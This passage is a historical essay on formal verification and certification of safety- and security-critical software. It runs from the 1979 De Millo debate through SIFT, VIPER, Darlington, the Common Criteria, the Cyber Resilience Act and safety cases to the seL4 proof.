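De Millo and colleagues also warned of a "Titanic effect", in which designers who are sure that a system cannot fail tend to remove the precautions that would limit the damage if it did. The designers of Euclid, a programming language intended for verified programs, had made no special provision for handling run-time errors because they did not expect verified programs to have any. De Millo and colleagues wanted programmers to aim for reliability, as engineers do, rather than perfection.

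### What a machine can read

The journal printed replies that November as *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979). Most of the writers were delighted. Allan Pomerantz, who managed business computing, thanked the authors for explaining why he need not look for proofs of his company's programs. Richard Hill, who had written statistical software for ten years, could not recall a case where a proof would have been useful. He cited a survey of 69 organisations whose staff spent 48 percent of their time maintaining and enhancing programs. Only 17 percent of that time, or about 8 percent of the total, went on emergency fixes and routine debugging. Users' requests for enhancements took more than twice as much time as these repairs. In such organisations, even a perfect method of proof would have saved only a small part of the staff's time.

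W. D. Maurer of George Washington University defended verification by comparing verifiers to compilers. Programmers trust a compiler without reading the machine code it produces, and he hoped they would one day trust a verifier in the same way. De Millo and colleagues had cited *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell took three volumes to reach elementary arithmetic, as evidence that formal proof was impractical. Maurer estimated that a computer running a million instructions a second could check all 1,907 pages in less than two hours, if each line took 100,000 instructions. At that rate the imaginary 20,000-line proof would take 33 minutes.

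The comparison between verifiers and compilers is imperfect, because programmers soon notice a bad compiler when their programs misbehave, while a verifier that wrongly accepts a program gives no such sign. Still, Maurer had answered the main objection, since the tedium of the steps does not matter if a machine checks them all.

Maurer also denied that verification was always boring. A colleague had been unable to prove that a certain short sorting program ever stopped. The program moves along a list of 100 numbers and compares each with the next. If a pair is in the right order, it moves forward one place. Otherwise it swaps the two numbers and moves back one place, or forward if it is already at the start. Since its position I goes both up and down, I alone does not show that the program will reach the end. Maurer was a mile down the interstate when he thought of counting U, the number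 of pairs anywhere in the list that are in the wrong order, and he rushed back to his colleague's office. The quantity that works is 2U − I + 99:

- When a pair is in order, U stays the same and I rises by 1, so the quantity falls by 1.
- When the program swaps and moves back, U and I both fall by 1, so the quantity falls by 2 − 1 = 1.
- When it swaps at the start of the list and moves forward, U falls by 1 and I rises by 1, so the quantity falls by 3.

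The quantity is a whole number that is never negative while the program is running, so it cannot keep falling forever, and the program must stop. De Millo and colleagues replied that Maurer had proved their point. They said he had enjoyed thinking about this program because it was short and clean, and they doubted he would do the same for a report-writing program inside an accounting package.

Leslie Lamport, then at SRI International, rejected the idea that a community decides whether a theorem is correct. He compared testing to the practice of geometers before Euclid, who could only test a theorem on a few diagrams. He also pointed out that the journal's policy on publishing programs, printed in the same issue as the paper attacking verification, covered indentation and comments but did not ask authors to show that their programs were correct. In a later note on his *Letter to the Editor*,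 Lamport called many of the paper's observations excellent but complained that it had offered a false choice between sensible engineers who ignored verification and naive enthusiasts who expected far too much of it. He admitted that there had been quite a few such enthusiasts.

Another correspondent, Harvey Abramson, asked who would verify the verifier. Robin Milner's group at Edinburgh already had a partial answer. *50 years of proof assistants* (Paulson, 2025) explains that the group's system, Edinburgh LCF, announced in 1975, kept the rules of logic in a small kernel. The rest of the system could search for a proof in any way, but only the kernel could label a statement a theorem, and only by applying a rule to axioms or earlier theorems. A mistake in the search might waste time, but it could not produce a false theorem unless the kernel was also wrong. As with a security kernel, people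 had to trust only a small part of the program.

Such systems took decades to mature. Paulson recalls that in 1985 his own version had no decimal notation, so a user could not write 2 + 2 = 4, and that other computer scientists regarded the field as a joke. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a machine-checked proof of the four-colour theorem, which Kempe had failed to prove. This removed most of the doubt about whether machines could check a long proof. People still had to read the specification and decide whether it described what they wanted. Maurer had conceded in 1979 that nobody could prove that a specification did so, and he expected verified programs to have bugs such as sending out a cheque for $0.00 because nobody had specified that they shouldn't.

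### SIFT and the peer review

SRI International designed a flight computer called SIFT (Software Implemented Fault Tolerance) for NASA, intended for future aircraft that might be too unstable for a crew to fly without a computer. NASA limited its probability of failure to 10^-9 for a ten-hour flight. Such a target is far beyond what testing can confirm, as Butler and Finelli later showed using the same figure, so the plan relied partly on proof.

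SIFT had five to eight identical processors. At least three of them carried out each task, and the software took the majority's answer and stopped using any processor that had failed permanently. The processors also had to keep their clocks roughly together, which is difficult when one is faulty. Suppose there are three clocks, and each processor sets its own to the middle of the three readings. Clock A reads 10:00 and clock B reads 10:02. Clock C is faulty, and shows 9:58 to A but 10:04 to B. A and B each already have the middle reading, so neither is corrected and they can drift apart. To test for this failure, a tester would have to think of a clock that gives different processors different times. The SIFT project produced important research on such failures.

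SRI tried to prove SIFT's design correct through a series of increasingly detailed descriptions, from a short statement of what the whole system should do down to conditions on each procedure in the Pascal program. In July 1983 about 20 researchers met in Atlanta to examine this work. De Millo hosted the meeting, and he and Lipton sat on the panel with Donald Good, J Moore and other advocates of verification.

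NASA's *Peer Review of a Formal Verification/Design Proof Methodology* (1985) reports that the review panel was dismayed by what it found in SRI's work on SIFT. SRI had published a claim that the main proof was complete "all the way from the most abstract specification to the PASCAL program". But SIFT's developers had written the delivered program before the most detailed specification was available, and SRI had worked on a tidied version of that program. The proof did not cover the assembly code, the compiler or the timing, and SRI had given up its original aim of proving something about failure rates. The panel agreed that the claims were "strongly misleading".

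The panel also discovered that three of the axioms were either inconsistent or did not match the ordinary mathematical ideas they were supposed to describe. A proof checker may not catch such a mistake, because it checks only whether the conclusions follow from the axioms. If two axioms contradict each other, every statement follows from them, including the statement that the computer never fails. SRI had hoped the top-level description would be short enough for people to check by reading it, but the panel of experts needed a day and a half to understand it.

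These findings support the argument that a proof needs readers, but they also narrow it. The panel found the bad axioms by reading them, and people may be willing to read a set of axioms even if no one will read thousands of lines of proof.

The unfinished proof had also been useful, because it exposed four faults in the design, all in how SIFT would cope with failures in special circumstances. SRI could not think of a test that would have revealed them, even after it knew what they were. SRI had also found so many small mistakes in the specifications that it no longer had much confidence in proofs that no machine had checked. In 1979 De Millo and colleagues had written that there was no objective evidence that an incomplete proof could find errors as well as ordinary testing did. The four faults are some evidence that such a proof can find different errors from testing, although the evidence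 came from SRI and nobody had spent the same effort on testing for comparison. The proof was worth much less to a certifier, because it was not about the program that SIFT ran.

### Fetzer and the physical machine

In September 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer published a different objection to verification in the same journal. He argued that advocates had made a category mistake by treating a program running on a physical machine as if it were a mathematical object.

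The division routine illustrates his point. Its proof assumes that the instruction r := r − y replaces r with the exact difference. This is true by definition on an abstract machine, but on a real one it is a claim about how electrons move through a chip, which people can support only by observation. A proof therefore cannot guarantee what a physical computer will do.

Ten researchers, including Good, Peter Neumann and Nancy Leveson, answered with an angry letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues, 1989). They complained that Fetzer had misrepresented their goal as an absolute guarantee and that the journal should not have published him. In a mailing-list message titled *Fetzer*, Ladkin (2019) remembers Fetzer as claiming that verification was impossible and that the US government should therefore stop paying for it. Ladkin refutes the first claim by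 pointing out that if a specification is always true, every program satisfies it, and the proof takes one step. This refutes the claim taken literally, but Fetzer was concerned with specifications about how a machine behaves. Fetzer later protested that he had always accepted verification as a branch of applied mathematics.

If so, the two sides were closer than they sounded. Three years before Fetzer's article, a panel member had commented in NASA's report on the SIFT meeting that nobody proves a system correct, only that abstract models of it have certain properties. SRI had added that proof and testing rest on different assumptions, so people can test whether the machine behaves like the model. Testers could never try every pair of numbers in the division routine, but they could check on many examples that the processor subtracts correctly. If it does, the proof covers the pairs they did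 not try.

This seems a good answer to the charge that proof is useless. But it also means that a certifier who promised a flawless computer based on a proof would be claiming too much, as Fetzer had said. Richard Clayton, a security researcher at Cambridge, discussed both attacks in *Tale of leaky data, bugs and spooks* (Times Higher Education, 2002). He had little patience for Fetzer's philosophy but thought the 1979 paper "still rings true". It struck him that slow, laborious proofs were badly suited to specifications and programs that kept changing.

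### VIPER, the chip sold as proved

The danger of overclaiming became commercial with VIPER (Verifiable Integrated Processor for Enhanced Reliability), a microprocessor that Britain's Ministry of Defence developed at its Royal Signals and Radar Establishment. MacKenzie explains in *Knowing Machines* that other manufacturers tested their chips repeatedly but could never test them completely. VIPER's developers aimed to provide a mathematical specification of what the chip should do and a proof that the detailed design met it. The proof work began in the mid-1980s, and the chip came on the market in 1987–88. People in Britain greeted it as a national triumph in a field that American companies dominated.

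The chain of proof had gaps. *Verification Techniques* gives an example from the part of the chip that does arithmetic on 32-bit numbers. This part was too difficult to analyse as a single unit, so the analysts divided it into eight four-bit slices. But a proof at another level assumed one complete 32-bit unit, and *Verification Techniques* reports that nobody could say for certain whether the eight slices were equivalent to that unit.

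For example, when the adder computes 15 plus 1, the first slice should output 0 and carry 1 to the second slice, which makes 16. If a designer left out the carry connection, each slice could still add its own four bits correctly, but the chip would output 0. Checking the slices separately therefore also requires a proof that they are connected correctly, but it leaves far fewer cases to check. A slice that adds two four-bit numbers and an incoming carry has only 2^9, or 512, possible inputs, while the whole adder has 2^65.

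Reviewers working for NASA concluded that VIPER's developers had checked it carefully but had not formally proved it. Charter Technologies, which had bought rights to sell VIPER, sued the ministry in 1991 over its claims about the design. The company went into liquidation before the case came to court, so no judge ruled on what a seller must do before calling a chip proved.

MacKenzie (1996), in *Proof and the computer*, found that specialists used the word "proof" in two senses. Logicians meant a formal proof that a machine could check, while mathematicians meant a rigorous argument that would convince other experts. A buyer who saw a chip advertised as "proved" could easily think this meant the chip would not go wrong.

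### Darlington's tables

Computers at the Darlington nuclear station in Ontario controlled when the reactors shut down, and Canada's nuclear regulator was not satisfied that the software was safe. Engineers tried to provide a rigorous argument for its safety, largely by hand. *Unrefined Sources and Materials on Trustworthy Computing* (Hamilton, 2002), a chronology based on MacKenzie's, records that the disputes delayed the plant's licence between 1986 and 1990.

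The engineers wrote the requirements and the software design as tables and then compared them. Lawford and Wassyng (2012), in *Formal Verification of Nuclear Systems*, describe the method as a check based on the "four-variable model". The four variables are the physical quantity the system monitors, the input the computer receives, the output the computer sends, and the physical quantity the system controls.

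Suppose a reactor must shut down whenever the true pressure is above 10 units, and the sensor may read up to 0.2 units too low. The program then has to act when its input is above 9.8. A threshold of 10 would seem to match the requirement, but the sensor could report a true pressure of 10.1 as 9.9, and the reactor would keep running. The method is a practical reply to Fetzer because it exposes this mistake by comparing the whole path, from the true pressure to the shutdown rods, with the requirement. It also forces the engineers to state how accurate they believe the sensor to be, which somebody can then test.

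Gaps are also much easier to see in a table than in several pages of English or code. If one column covers inputs below 9.6 and the next covers inputs above 9.8, a reader will probably notice that nobody has decided what to do in between.

Darlington is a counterexample to the claim that nobody would read the verification of a real system. People will read one if they are paid to and the regulator insists. But shutdown software is small and stable, with a simple purpose, and checking it still helped delay the start-up of a finished power station. An idle station earns nothing while its owner pays interest on its construction costs. Few other customers could have borne the cost of such a delay, or would have wanted to repeat the checking after every change.

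### Defence Standard 00-55

The Ministry of Defence nevertheless made formal proof compulsory for the most safety-critical software it bought. It issued the requirement in 1991, the year of the VIPER lawsuit, as Interim Defence Standard 00-55. This went further than the Orange Book, which had dropped proof of code. A full version of the standard followed in 1997.

In December 2004 the ministry replaced 00-55 with a new edition of a broader safety standard, 00-56, which set goals instead of prescribing methods. A contractor had to produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system was safe enough for its intended use. Proof could still be part of the evidence, but so could tests or a record of past use. The ministry no longer required proof even for the most dangerous software, a requirement that few suppliers could have met for a large system. The change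 also suited the ministry because it wanted to buy more civil equipment, whose makers might never have written a formal specification, and to make contractors responsible for choosing their own methods.

### "How did software get so reliable without proof?"

By the mid-1990s Hoare, one of the founders of program proof, thought the case for it needed rethinking. In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (1996), he recalled that twenty years earlier it had been reasonable to expect errors to severely limit the size of programs. Yet by then telephone exchanges were running continuously on tens of millions of lines of code, with thousands of updates a year, and almost nobody had proved any of it correct.

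He thought that software companies had succeeded largely by doing what other engineers did. They planned their projects, had experienced people review each stage, and tested thoroughly. He argued that tests were valuable mainly for what they revealed about the people and methods that had produced the code. If a program fails a test, a good manager looks for the weakness that let the mistake through.

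Fixing errors one at a time had also worked better than expected. Hoare compared bugs to mosquitoes. Programmers swat the few that bite at once, and users live with the many that hardly ever bite. If a mature system contains 500,000 errors that each cause a failure once in 5,000 years, users will meet about 100 of them a year. Even if programmers correct every error that users meet, they will need 1,000 years to remove 100,000 errors and reduce the failure rate by 20 percent. Hoare suggested that after a certain point, both supplier and customer do better to leave such errors alone. Edward Adams had found this pattern in IBM's products, but Hoare acknowledged that it was a conjecture for software in general.

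His last engineering explanation was over-engineering. Programmers used simple methods that wasted memory, checked for conditions that should never arise, and wrote programs that searched a system's records for suspicious entries and reset them. In one kind of system such checks had raised the average time between crashes from hours to months. Occasionally losing data did little harm in a telephone exchange, though he noted that it would be unacceptable in air traffic control. De Millo and colleagues had recommended much the same approach in 1979, including the precautions they feared verifiers would leave out.

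Hoare still thought research on proof had been worthwhile. Programmers had largely given up the goto statement, as Dijkstra had wanted, and their compilers checked for errors such as using text as a number. Hoare credited the theory of proof with explaining why such practices made programs easier to reason about. He also thought proof might soon reveal rare faults in the most difficult parts of large systems, such as the rules that stop two programs from changing the same data at once.

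### Counting the deaths

Hoare's most striking evidence came from MacKenzie's count of deaths in accidents involving computers. In Hoare's summary, several thousand people had died, but software errors explained only ten or so deaths. Most of these were cancer patients who had received the wrong dose of radiation. The best-known cases involved the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, found that the machine had given six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, and that some of them had died.

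The count is good evidence that the predictions of mass death from software bugs had been wrong, and that societies could use a great deal of unproved software with few deaths from programming errors. It is much weaker evidence of how often critical software fails, because nobody had added up the hours it had run. The first airliner with fully computerised flight controls had entered service only in 1988, and engineers often kept a mechanical or electrical backup for the most dangerous functions.

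The result also depends heavily on definitions. A reviewer in Times Higher Education (*Hi-tech, low tech, best tech*) remarked that MacKenzie had spent eight pages defining the words "computer-related accidental deaths". In February 1991, an American Patriot missile battery failed to intercept an Iraqi missile because its software had let a small timing error build up over days of running, and 28 soldiers died. Counting those deaths as accidents caused by software nearly quadruples the total, which is otherwise about ten. The narrow count also excludes deaths caused by confusing displays or by software that correctly implemented bad requirements, which a proof of the code would not have prevented.

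Accident deaths are also weak evidence about security, because an attacker would look for the rare errors that Hoare's customers hardly ever encounter.

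## From 1999: What safety and security certificates promise, and why they differ

By the end of the 1990s, neither safety nor security certifiers expected flawless software. Safety certifiers could still take some comfort in most remaining errors being rare, but security certifiers could not.

### A flaw that one input in a trillion triggers

Suppose a controller receives a number between 1 and 10^12 every second and fails on exactly one value. If all values are equally likely, it fails on average once in 10^12 seconds, or about 31,700 years, which is 3.6 × 10^-9 failures per hour. This is well below aviation's limit of 10^-7 per hour for a hazardous failure condition, so a safety engineer could tolerate the flaw if it caused such a condition.

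An attacker who buys one of these controllers can try the numbers in turn. At a million a second, the search takes at most 11.6 days, and about six on average. The attacker can then send the fatal number to every controller of the same model when it would do the most harm. The figure of 31,700 years holds only for random inputs, so it does not apply when an attacker chooses them.

Fixing flaws also helps less against an attacker. Suppose that ten of the numbers cause a failure, and programmers correct nine. The failure rate with random inputs falls by 90 percent, but the attacker's average search for a failing number grows only from about 25 hours to about six days.

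Rushby (1993), in *Critical System Properties*, explains that a software failure rate is the chance of meeting a sequence of inputs that triggers a fault, so it depends on where the program runs as well as on its code. Attackers rarely need to try every input, which would be hopeless for a routine with 2^128 possible input pairs. They can read the program, or compare it with a corrected version to see what the programmers changed.

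Small probabilities do protect against an adversary when the defender supplies the randomness. A cipher designer can accept a one in 2^128 chance that somebody guesses a key, because the owner picks the key at random and can replace it. A programming error, however, is the same in every copy of the software and stays there until somebody fixes it.

Thinking only about adversaries can be just as misleading. Rushby describes a weapon that required many independent secret codes before anyone could release it. The calculated chance of accidental authorisation was below 2^-429. But the program compared the codes in a way that would have accepted any code if a single bit in the processor had been stuck at zero. Safety engineers normally ask what happens when a part breaks, but in the early 1990s Rushby knew of no secure system whose designers had used that kind of hazard analysis.

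### Functions and assurance come apart

The Common Criteria, which several governments adopted in 1999 to replace the Orange Book and its European counterpart, separated what a product does from how thoroughly evaluators examine it. The developer lists the product's security functions in a document called a security target. Buyers or governments can also write a standard list, called a protection profile, for a type of product such as firewalls. A separately chosen evaluation assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7, sets how thorough the examination is.

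At EAL1, evaluators mainly test the functions. At EAL4, they also study the design and some of the source code. Kleidermacher points out in *Operating Systems* that EAL7 requires a formal design and a mathematical proof that the system upholds its security policies. Even EAL7 does not require proof of the code.

This arrangement gave European governments the separation they had wanted, but buyers could not tell from an assurance level alone which functions the evaluators had examined. Stephen Walker, who had started the US evaluation programme, already disliked the trend in 1992, when American officials drafted criteria that partly adopted this separation. He told MacKenzie and Pottinger that "you can pick and choose whatever you want", and predicted that people would do so and get badly hurt.

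High assurance did not sell any better under the new criteria. STOP is a descendant of Honeywell's SCOMP, the first system to earn an A1 rating. Its owner, BAE Systems (2012), announced a certificate for STOP at EAL4+, meaning EAL4 with some additional requirements. The company described this as the highest rating that countries recognised under their mutual agreements. A manufacturer seeking a higher rating would have had to pay for assurance that foreign governments had not agreed to accept.

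At first, evaluations under the Common Criteria closely resembled the old ones. Manufacturers still produced thick design documents, and evaluators issued frequent interpretations of the rules. Lipner reports that by 2005 some of the national schemes had begun to question the whole process, because evaluated products were no better at resisting attack. The members eventually decided that these detailed examinations brought no benefit, and turned to narrow lists of security features, with tests that each one worked.

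In early 2014 the US scheme applied this reasoning to operating systems, the products for which the Orange Book had been written. It announced that evaluating them broadly did not improve security enough to justify the cost, and that evaluators would test specific features instead. The scheme first issued its list of these features in its new form in August 2015. The National Information Assurance Partnership's *Protection Profile for General Purpose Operating Systems* (2022) is a recent version, whose additions include two-factor authentication. Oracle obtained a certificate for its Linux 7 against an earlier version, and also at EAL1, the lowest level.

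Narrow tests are cheaper, and two laboratories should get the same result from them, but they cover very little of what an attacker might try. A laboratory can check that an account locks after five wrong passwords, for example, and miss a mistake elsewhere in the operating system that lets a program read any file without a password. Anderson's panel worried about such mistakes in 1972. Lipner's evidence is a good reason to stop paying for broad evaluations that failed to prevent them, but it gives no reason to think narrow tests will prevent them.

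### "Without known exploitable vulnerabilities"

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which became law in 2024, covers most hardware and software that can connect to another device or a network. It requires manufacturers to ensure that products go on the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities", which sounds closer to the old aim. Danish Standards' *Essential Cybersecurity Requirements* (2025) reproduces this wording.

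The words "known" and "exploitable" make the requirement much weaker than flawlessness. A vulnerability counts as exploitable only if an adversary could use it effectively "under practical operational conditions", so a weakness that can be exploited only in a laboratory may not count. The vulnerability must also be known. If the controller with one fatal number were for sale in Europe, the manufacturer could meet this requirement until someone found the number. Once a researcher reported it, the manufacturer would have to correct the program before putting more controllers on the market.

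A rule limited to "known" vulnerabilities might reward manufacturers for not looking for them, so the Act also regulates how they handle vulnerabilities during a product's support period. The assessment covers planning, design, testing and maintenance as well as the product. The 2022 proposal, which *Cyber Resilience Act Annex 1* quotes, would have required manufacturers to distribute available security patches "without delay and free of charge". The Act therefore combines a limited claim about the product on the day of sale with a claim about the manufacturer's care before and after the sale.

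In most cases the manufacturer makes these claims itself:

- For ordinary products, the manufacturer carries out the assessment and declares that the product complies.
- For "important" products in class I, it may do the same only if it follows recognised standards or certification schemes. Otherwise an outside body must take part.
- For important products in class II, an outside body must always take part.
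- For "critical" products, the European Commission may require a formal cybersecurity certificate.

The Act's rules for approving the outside bodies have applied since 11 June 2026. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and any vulnerability in their products that attackers are exploiting, with an early warning within 24 hours of learning about them. The other requirements, including the one about known vulnerabilities and the general duty to handle vulnerabilities, apply from 11 December 2027.

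The legislators acknowledged in the Act's preamble that a compliant product may still present a significant risk, in which case authorities should make the manufacturer remove the risk, or withdraw or recall the product.

### A safety case and its weak points

Safety regulators in several industries have moved towards the safety case, which Britain's Ministry of Defence adopted for software when it dropped compulsory proof. The developer has to state what makes the system safe, instead of showing only that it followed a standard. Rushby divides such a case into claims, argument and evidence, and mentions fire in an aircraft's cargo hold as a typical hazard. With some invented numbers, part of a case about it might look like this:

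- The claim is that a cargo fire will destroy the aircraft less than once in a billion flight hours.
- The argument is that fires start less than once in ten million hours, and that the automatic extinguishing system fails to put out fewer than one in 100. Multiplying 10^-7 by 10^-2 gives 10^-9.
- The evidence for the first figure is the airlines' records of past fires. The evidence for the second is a series of test fires in a mock hold. About 460 tests without a failure would support it with 99 percent confidence.

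Setting out the reasoning makes it easier to challenge. The multiplication assumes that the fire does not damage the system that is supposed to put it out. If the system's cable runs through the hold, a fire might burn through it before the system goes off. The developer would then have to move the cable or show that it can survive the heat. The system also creates new hazards, such as going off when there is no fire, and the case has to deal with these too.

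A standard such as DO-178B does not state an argument of this kind, though Rushby suggests that its committee must have had one in mind when deciding what evidence to require. If the standard does not suit an unusual system, the developer may meet every objective without anyone noticing that something important is missing. A safety case can be tailored to the system and leaves room for new methods. But a standard contains the experience of a whole industry, while a safety case may depend on a few people who have never written one before.

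The best-known failure concerned the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. On 2 September 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had ignited on an exposed hot pipe, according to *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), a later speech by the lawyer who led the inquiry. The aircraft had a safety case, which BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had written with another company, QinetiQ, as independent adviser. Preparing it had taken nearly four years, from April 2001 to March 2005, and cost more than £400,000, according to an extract in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

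In *The Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave (2009) called this safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that had missed the key dangers. Most of the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the case as paperwork. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes his conclusion that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident.

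The Nimrod accident had nothing to do with software, but a software safety case could easily fail in the same way. The people who write one usually work for the organisation that wants the approval, and they can look for evidence that supports the claim while ignoring evidence against it. An independent adviser did not prevent this on the Nimrod. However, Haddon-Cave mainly criticised the people who did the work, and people who already believe that an aircraft is safe can follow a standard as carelessly as they write a safety case.

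A good safety case still promises more than a Common Criteria certificate. The safety case covers how a whole system will behave in a particular use, including when parts of it fail. The American Common Criteria certificates for operating systems confirm that one version of a product passed a fixed set of tests.

### Different sponsors and different secrets

The difference between random and chosen inputs explains why security certifiers could not simply copy aviation's failure rates, but not why the designers of secure systems neglected hazard analysis or why safety engineers were slow to use security kernels. MacKenzie and Pottinger point to organisational differences. Different bodies paid for the two kinds of work, and only some suppliers did both. The US military dominated computer security, whereas Europe was much more important in safety.

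Attitudes to secrecy also differed, even within security. The National Security Agency's codemakers kept their methods secret, while its computer security specialists wanted outsiders to look for mistakes. Some of these specialists asked why anyone should hide the details of a system that had been proved secure. The developers of BLACKER, the A1 network protection system, kept its specifications at the lowest classification they could to encourage peer review, but they still had to classify the specifications of individual devices as Secret or higher. Clark Weissman presented a paper on the project at a conference in 1988 but could not publish it until 1992.

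Aviation was far more open. Rushby notes that investigators publish reports on accidents and incidents, and that US law requires the meetings where the industry writes its software guidelines to be open to the public. An engineer at one company can therefore learn from a failure at another. Buyers of secure systems had no comparable record until independent researchers began publishing vulnerabilities in large numbers.

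These organisational barriers were probably easier to overcome than the problem of the adversary. When engineers had to address safety and security in the same machine, they borrowed from both traditions.

### Kernels for safety

The Boeing 777, which entered service in 1995, was an early example. Some versions physically connected the entertainment units at passengers' seats to flight-critical computers, so the developers had to make sure that no passenger could use that connection to interfere with the controls. They also used tiger teams, a traditional security method, to test the barriers between programs in the flight-control software.

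Such barriers became more important as aircraft designers stopped giving each function its own computer. When the autopilot and the flight management system ran on separate machines, a faulty autopilot could send the other system bad data but could not stop it from calculating. Newer aircraft run many functions on shared computers, so the operating system has to keep them apart, which is called partitioning. Rushby had proposed much the same thing for security in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, with a kernel that would make one processor behave like several separate ones and leave decisions about who may see what to other programs.

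Partitioning works only if it is configured correctly. On a modern aircraft, the file that specifies how the shared computers divide their resources may run to hundreds of thousands of lines. A mistake in it could give one program access to another's memory even if the operating system worked perfectly.

Rushby (1989) concluded in *Kernels for Safety?* that a kernel could guarantee the absence of certain faults of commission, in which a system does something it should not. It could not prevent faults of omission, in which the system fails to do something it should. A kernel controls the programs above it by withholding facilities from them. In a radiation therapy machine, for example, it could keep the beam off unless a shield was in place, however badly the rest of the software behaved, but it could not make that software give the patient the right dose.

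Wika and Knight developed this idea into a design in *A Safety Kernel Architecture*. Their kernel enforces safety rules independently of the application programs, so developers can verify a small kernel instead of a large application. The approach works best for machines that are safe when they do nothing, such as a radiation therapy machine, which can stop during a treatment. It works less well for flight-control computers because they must keep running throughout a flight.

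### Standards that cover both

In recent years, standards bodies have tried to make safety certification cover deliberate attacks. The FAA's general guidance on safety analysis still leaves out sabotage. In 2014 RTCA, the organisation behind DO-178C, published DO-326A, a separate process for dealing with deliberate electronic interference. Developers work out how an attacker might reach each system on an aircraft and what would happen if the attack succeeded. They grade the consequences on the same scale that safety analysts use, from minor to catastrophic. European regulators added cybersecurity to their certification rules for large aircraft in 2020, and the FAA proposed similar rules in August 2024.

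Safety and security can share a scale of consequences, but a shared scale of likelihood is much harder to construct. IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control systems, avoids this problem by grading protection according to the attacker it should withstand.

| Security level | Attacker or event that the system should withstand |
|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental misuse |
| 2 | A deliberate attack with simple means, few resources, general skills and low motivation |
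| 3 | A sophisticated attack with moderate resources, specialised skills and moderate motivation |
| 4 | A sophisticated attack with extensive resources, specialised skills and high motivation |

These levels look like the four safety integrity levels of IEC 61508, but nobody can convert one scale into the other. Integrity level 4 means fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours of continuous operation. Security level 4 describes a kind of opponent but doesn't specify how often that opponent will attack or succeed, so engineers have no basis for deriving a failure rate from it.

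The rules for vehicles concentrate on the manufacturer. Under UN Regulation 155, which came into force in 2021, a carmaker must show that it has a system for managing cybersecurity throughout a vehicle's life, from design to the years after sale. It must then show how it applied that system to each new type of vehicle, watch for new attacks, and report to the approval authority at least once a year. The European Union has required this for all new vehicles since July 2024. Like the Cyber Resilience Act, the regulation treats security as continuing work, because a car that nobody knew how to attack when it was approved may be easy to attack a year later.

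### Where the two still conflict

Rushby expected safety and security to be largely compatible, because both benefit when the parts of a system affect each other in only a few, well-understood ways. But he found cases where one requirement undermines the other. Suppose an aircraft can carry 20 tons of cargo, and the loading system shows a clerk without a security clearance that 15 tons are on board. The clerk asks to add another ton, and the system refuses. The clerk can conclude that the aircraft is also carrying more than four tons of secret cargo. If the system had accepted the request in order to keep the secret, it would have overloaded the aircraft. Planners could permanently reserve five tons for secret cargo, but that space would go unused on most flights.

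A safe response to a fault can also help an attacker. Rushby describes a reactor protection program that checks several measurements and marks the dangerous ones. If the program starts with every measurement marked safe and then stalls, it may miss a real danger. A safer version starts with every measurement marked dangerous and clears each one after checking it, so that a stall shuts the reactor down. But an attacker who can make this version stall can turn off a power station at will.

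The most common conflict is over how quickly software may change. Security depends on installing corrections soon after somebody discovers a flaw, especially since attackers can use the correction to locate the flaw, but safety certification depends on knowing exactly which version the evidence describes. Even a small change may invalidate earlier tests, and developers have to work out which ones to repeat.

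Security certificates have the same problem. The Budapest laboratory took 14 months to evaluate one release of the Commvault backup program. If a manufacturer issued a security patch every month during an evaluation that long, the release would be 14 patches out of date when it was certified. The buyer could then use the certified version, with flaws that attackers might already know, or a safer version that nobody had certified. The Common Criteria countries allow a shorter procedure for minor changes, but somebody still has to decide which changes are minor.

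The Cyber Resilience Act is more flexible. It distinguishes ordinary changes from a "substantial modification", which affects the product's compliance or intended purpose. A patch that only fixes a vulnerability should not normally count as substantial, so the manufacturer could release it without repeating the whole assessment. But the Act does not apply to medical devices, most road vehicles or certified aviation products, which have their own rules. A hasty patch to one of these products could kill someone, so each industry's regulators still have to settle the conflict between patching quickly and recertifying carefully.

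Aviation can sometimes act quickly. On 28 November 2025 Airbus announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt flight-control data on A320-family aircraft. About 6,000 aircraft were affected, and airlines dealt with most of them within days because the remedy for most was to reinstall an earlier version of the software, which regulators had already approved. That remedy is much less useful against an attacker, since the earlier version often contains the vulnerability.

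## From 2009: Proof of code returns

In 2004 Britain's Ministry of Defence stopped requiring proof of even the most dangerous software it bought. Yet in 2009 a research team in Australia completed a proof of the code of a whole operating-system kernel, a task the UCLA group had left unfinished about thirty years earlier.

### The first proved kernel

The seL4 kernel had 8,700 lines of C. Its proof took about 20 person-years and ran to 200,000 lines, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). At 250 working days a year, the team verified about 1.7 lines of code per person per day, no faster than the early Gypsy project's estimate of two to six. The team had tools that could handle ordinary C, but it also had a small kernel and enough money to finish.

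The developers kept seL4 small by leaving out the file system and the network software, which run above it as ordinary programs. The kernel manages memory, switches between programs, passes messages and controls access with capabilities, much as the designers of PSOS had planned. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* says seL4 performs better than any other kernel of its class, so a verified kernel no longer had to be slow, as KSOS and KVM were.

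The main proof shows that the C code never does anything an abstract specification forbids. Suppose the specification requires only that the kernel next run some program that is ready, while the code searches a set of queues to pick one. The proof must show that the search always picks a ready program. Any rule that holds for everything the specification allows also holds for the code, so the team could prove many security properties about the much simpler specification.

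One of these properties is that a program can change data only if the access policy allows it. Another is that no program gains more rights than the policy gives it. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman had shown that no algorithm can settle such questions for every system, but the seL4 team had to settle them for only one system, under policies that met certain conditions.

Secrecy is harder to prove, because a kernel could obey the rule "run some ready program" and still reveal a secret digit to the clerk by running the clerk's program first whenever the digit was 1. The team did prove a form of noninterference, under stricter conditions on how the system is set up. That proof covers storage channels inside the kernel but not timing channels.

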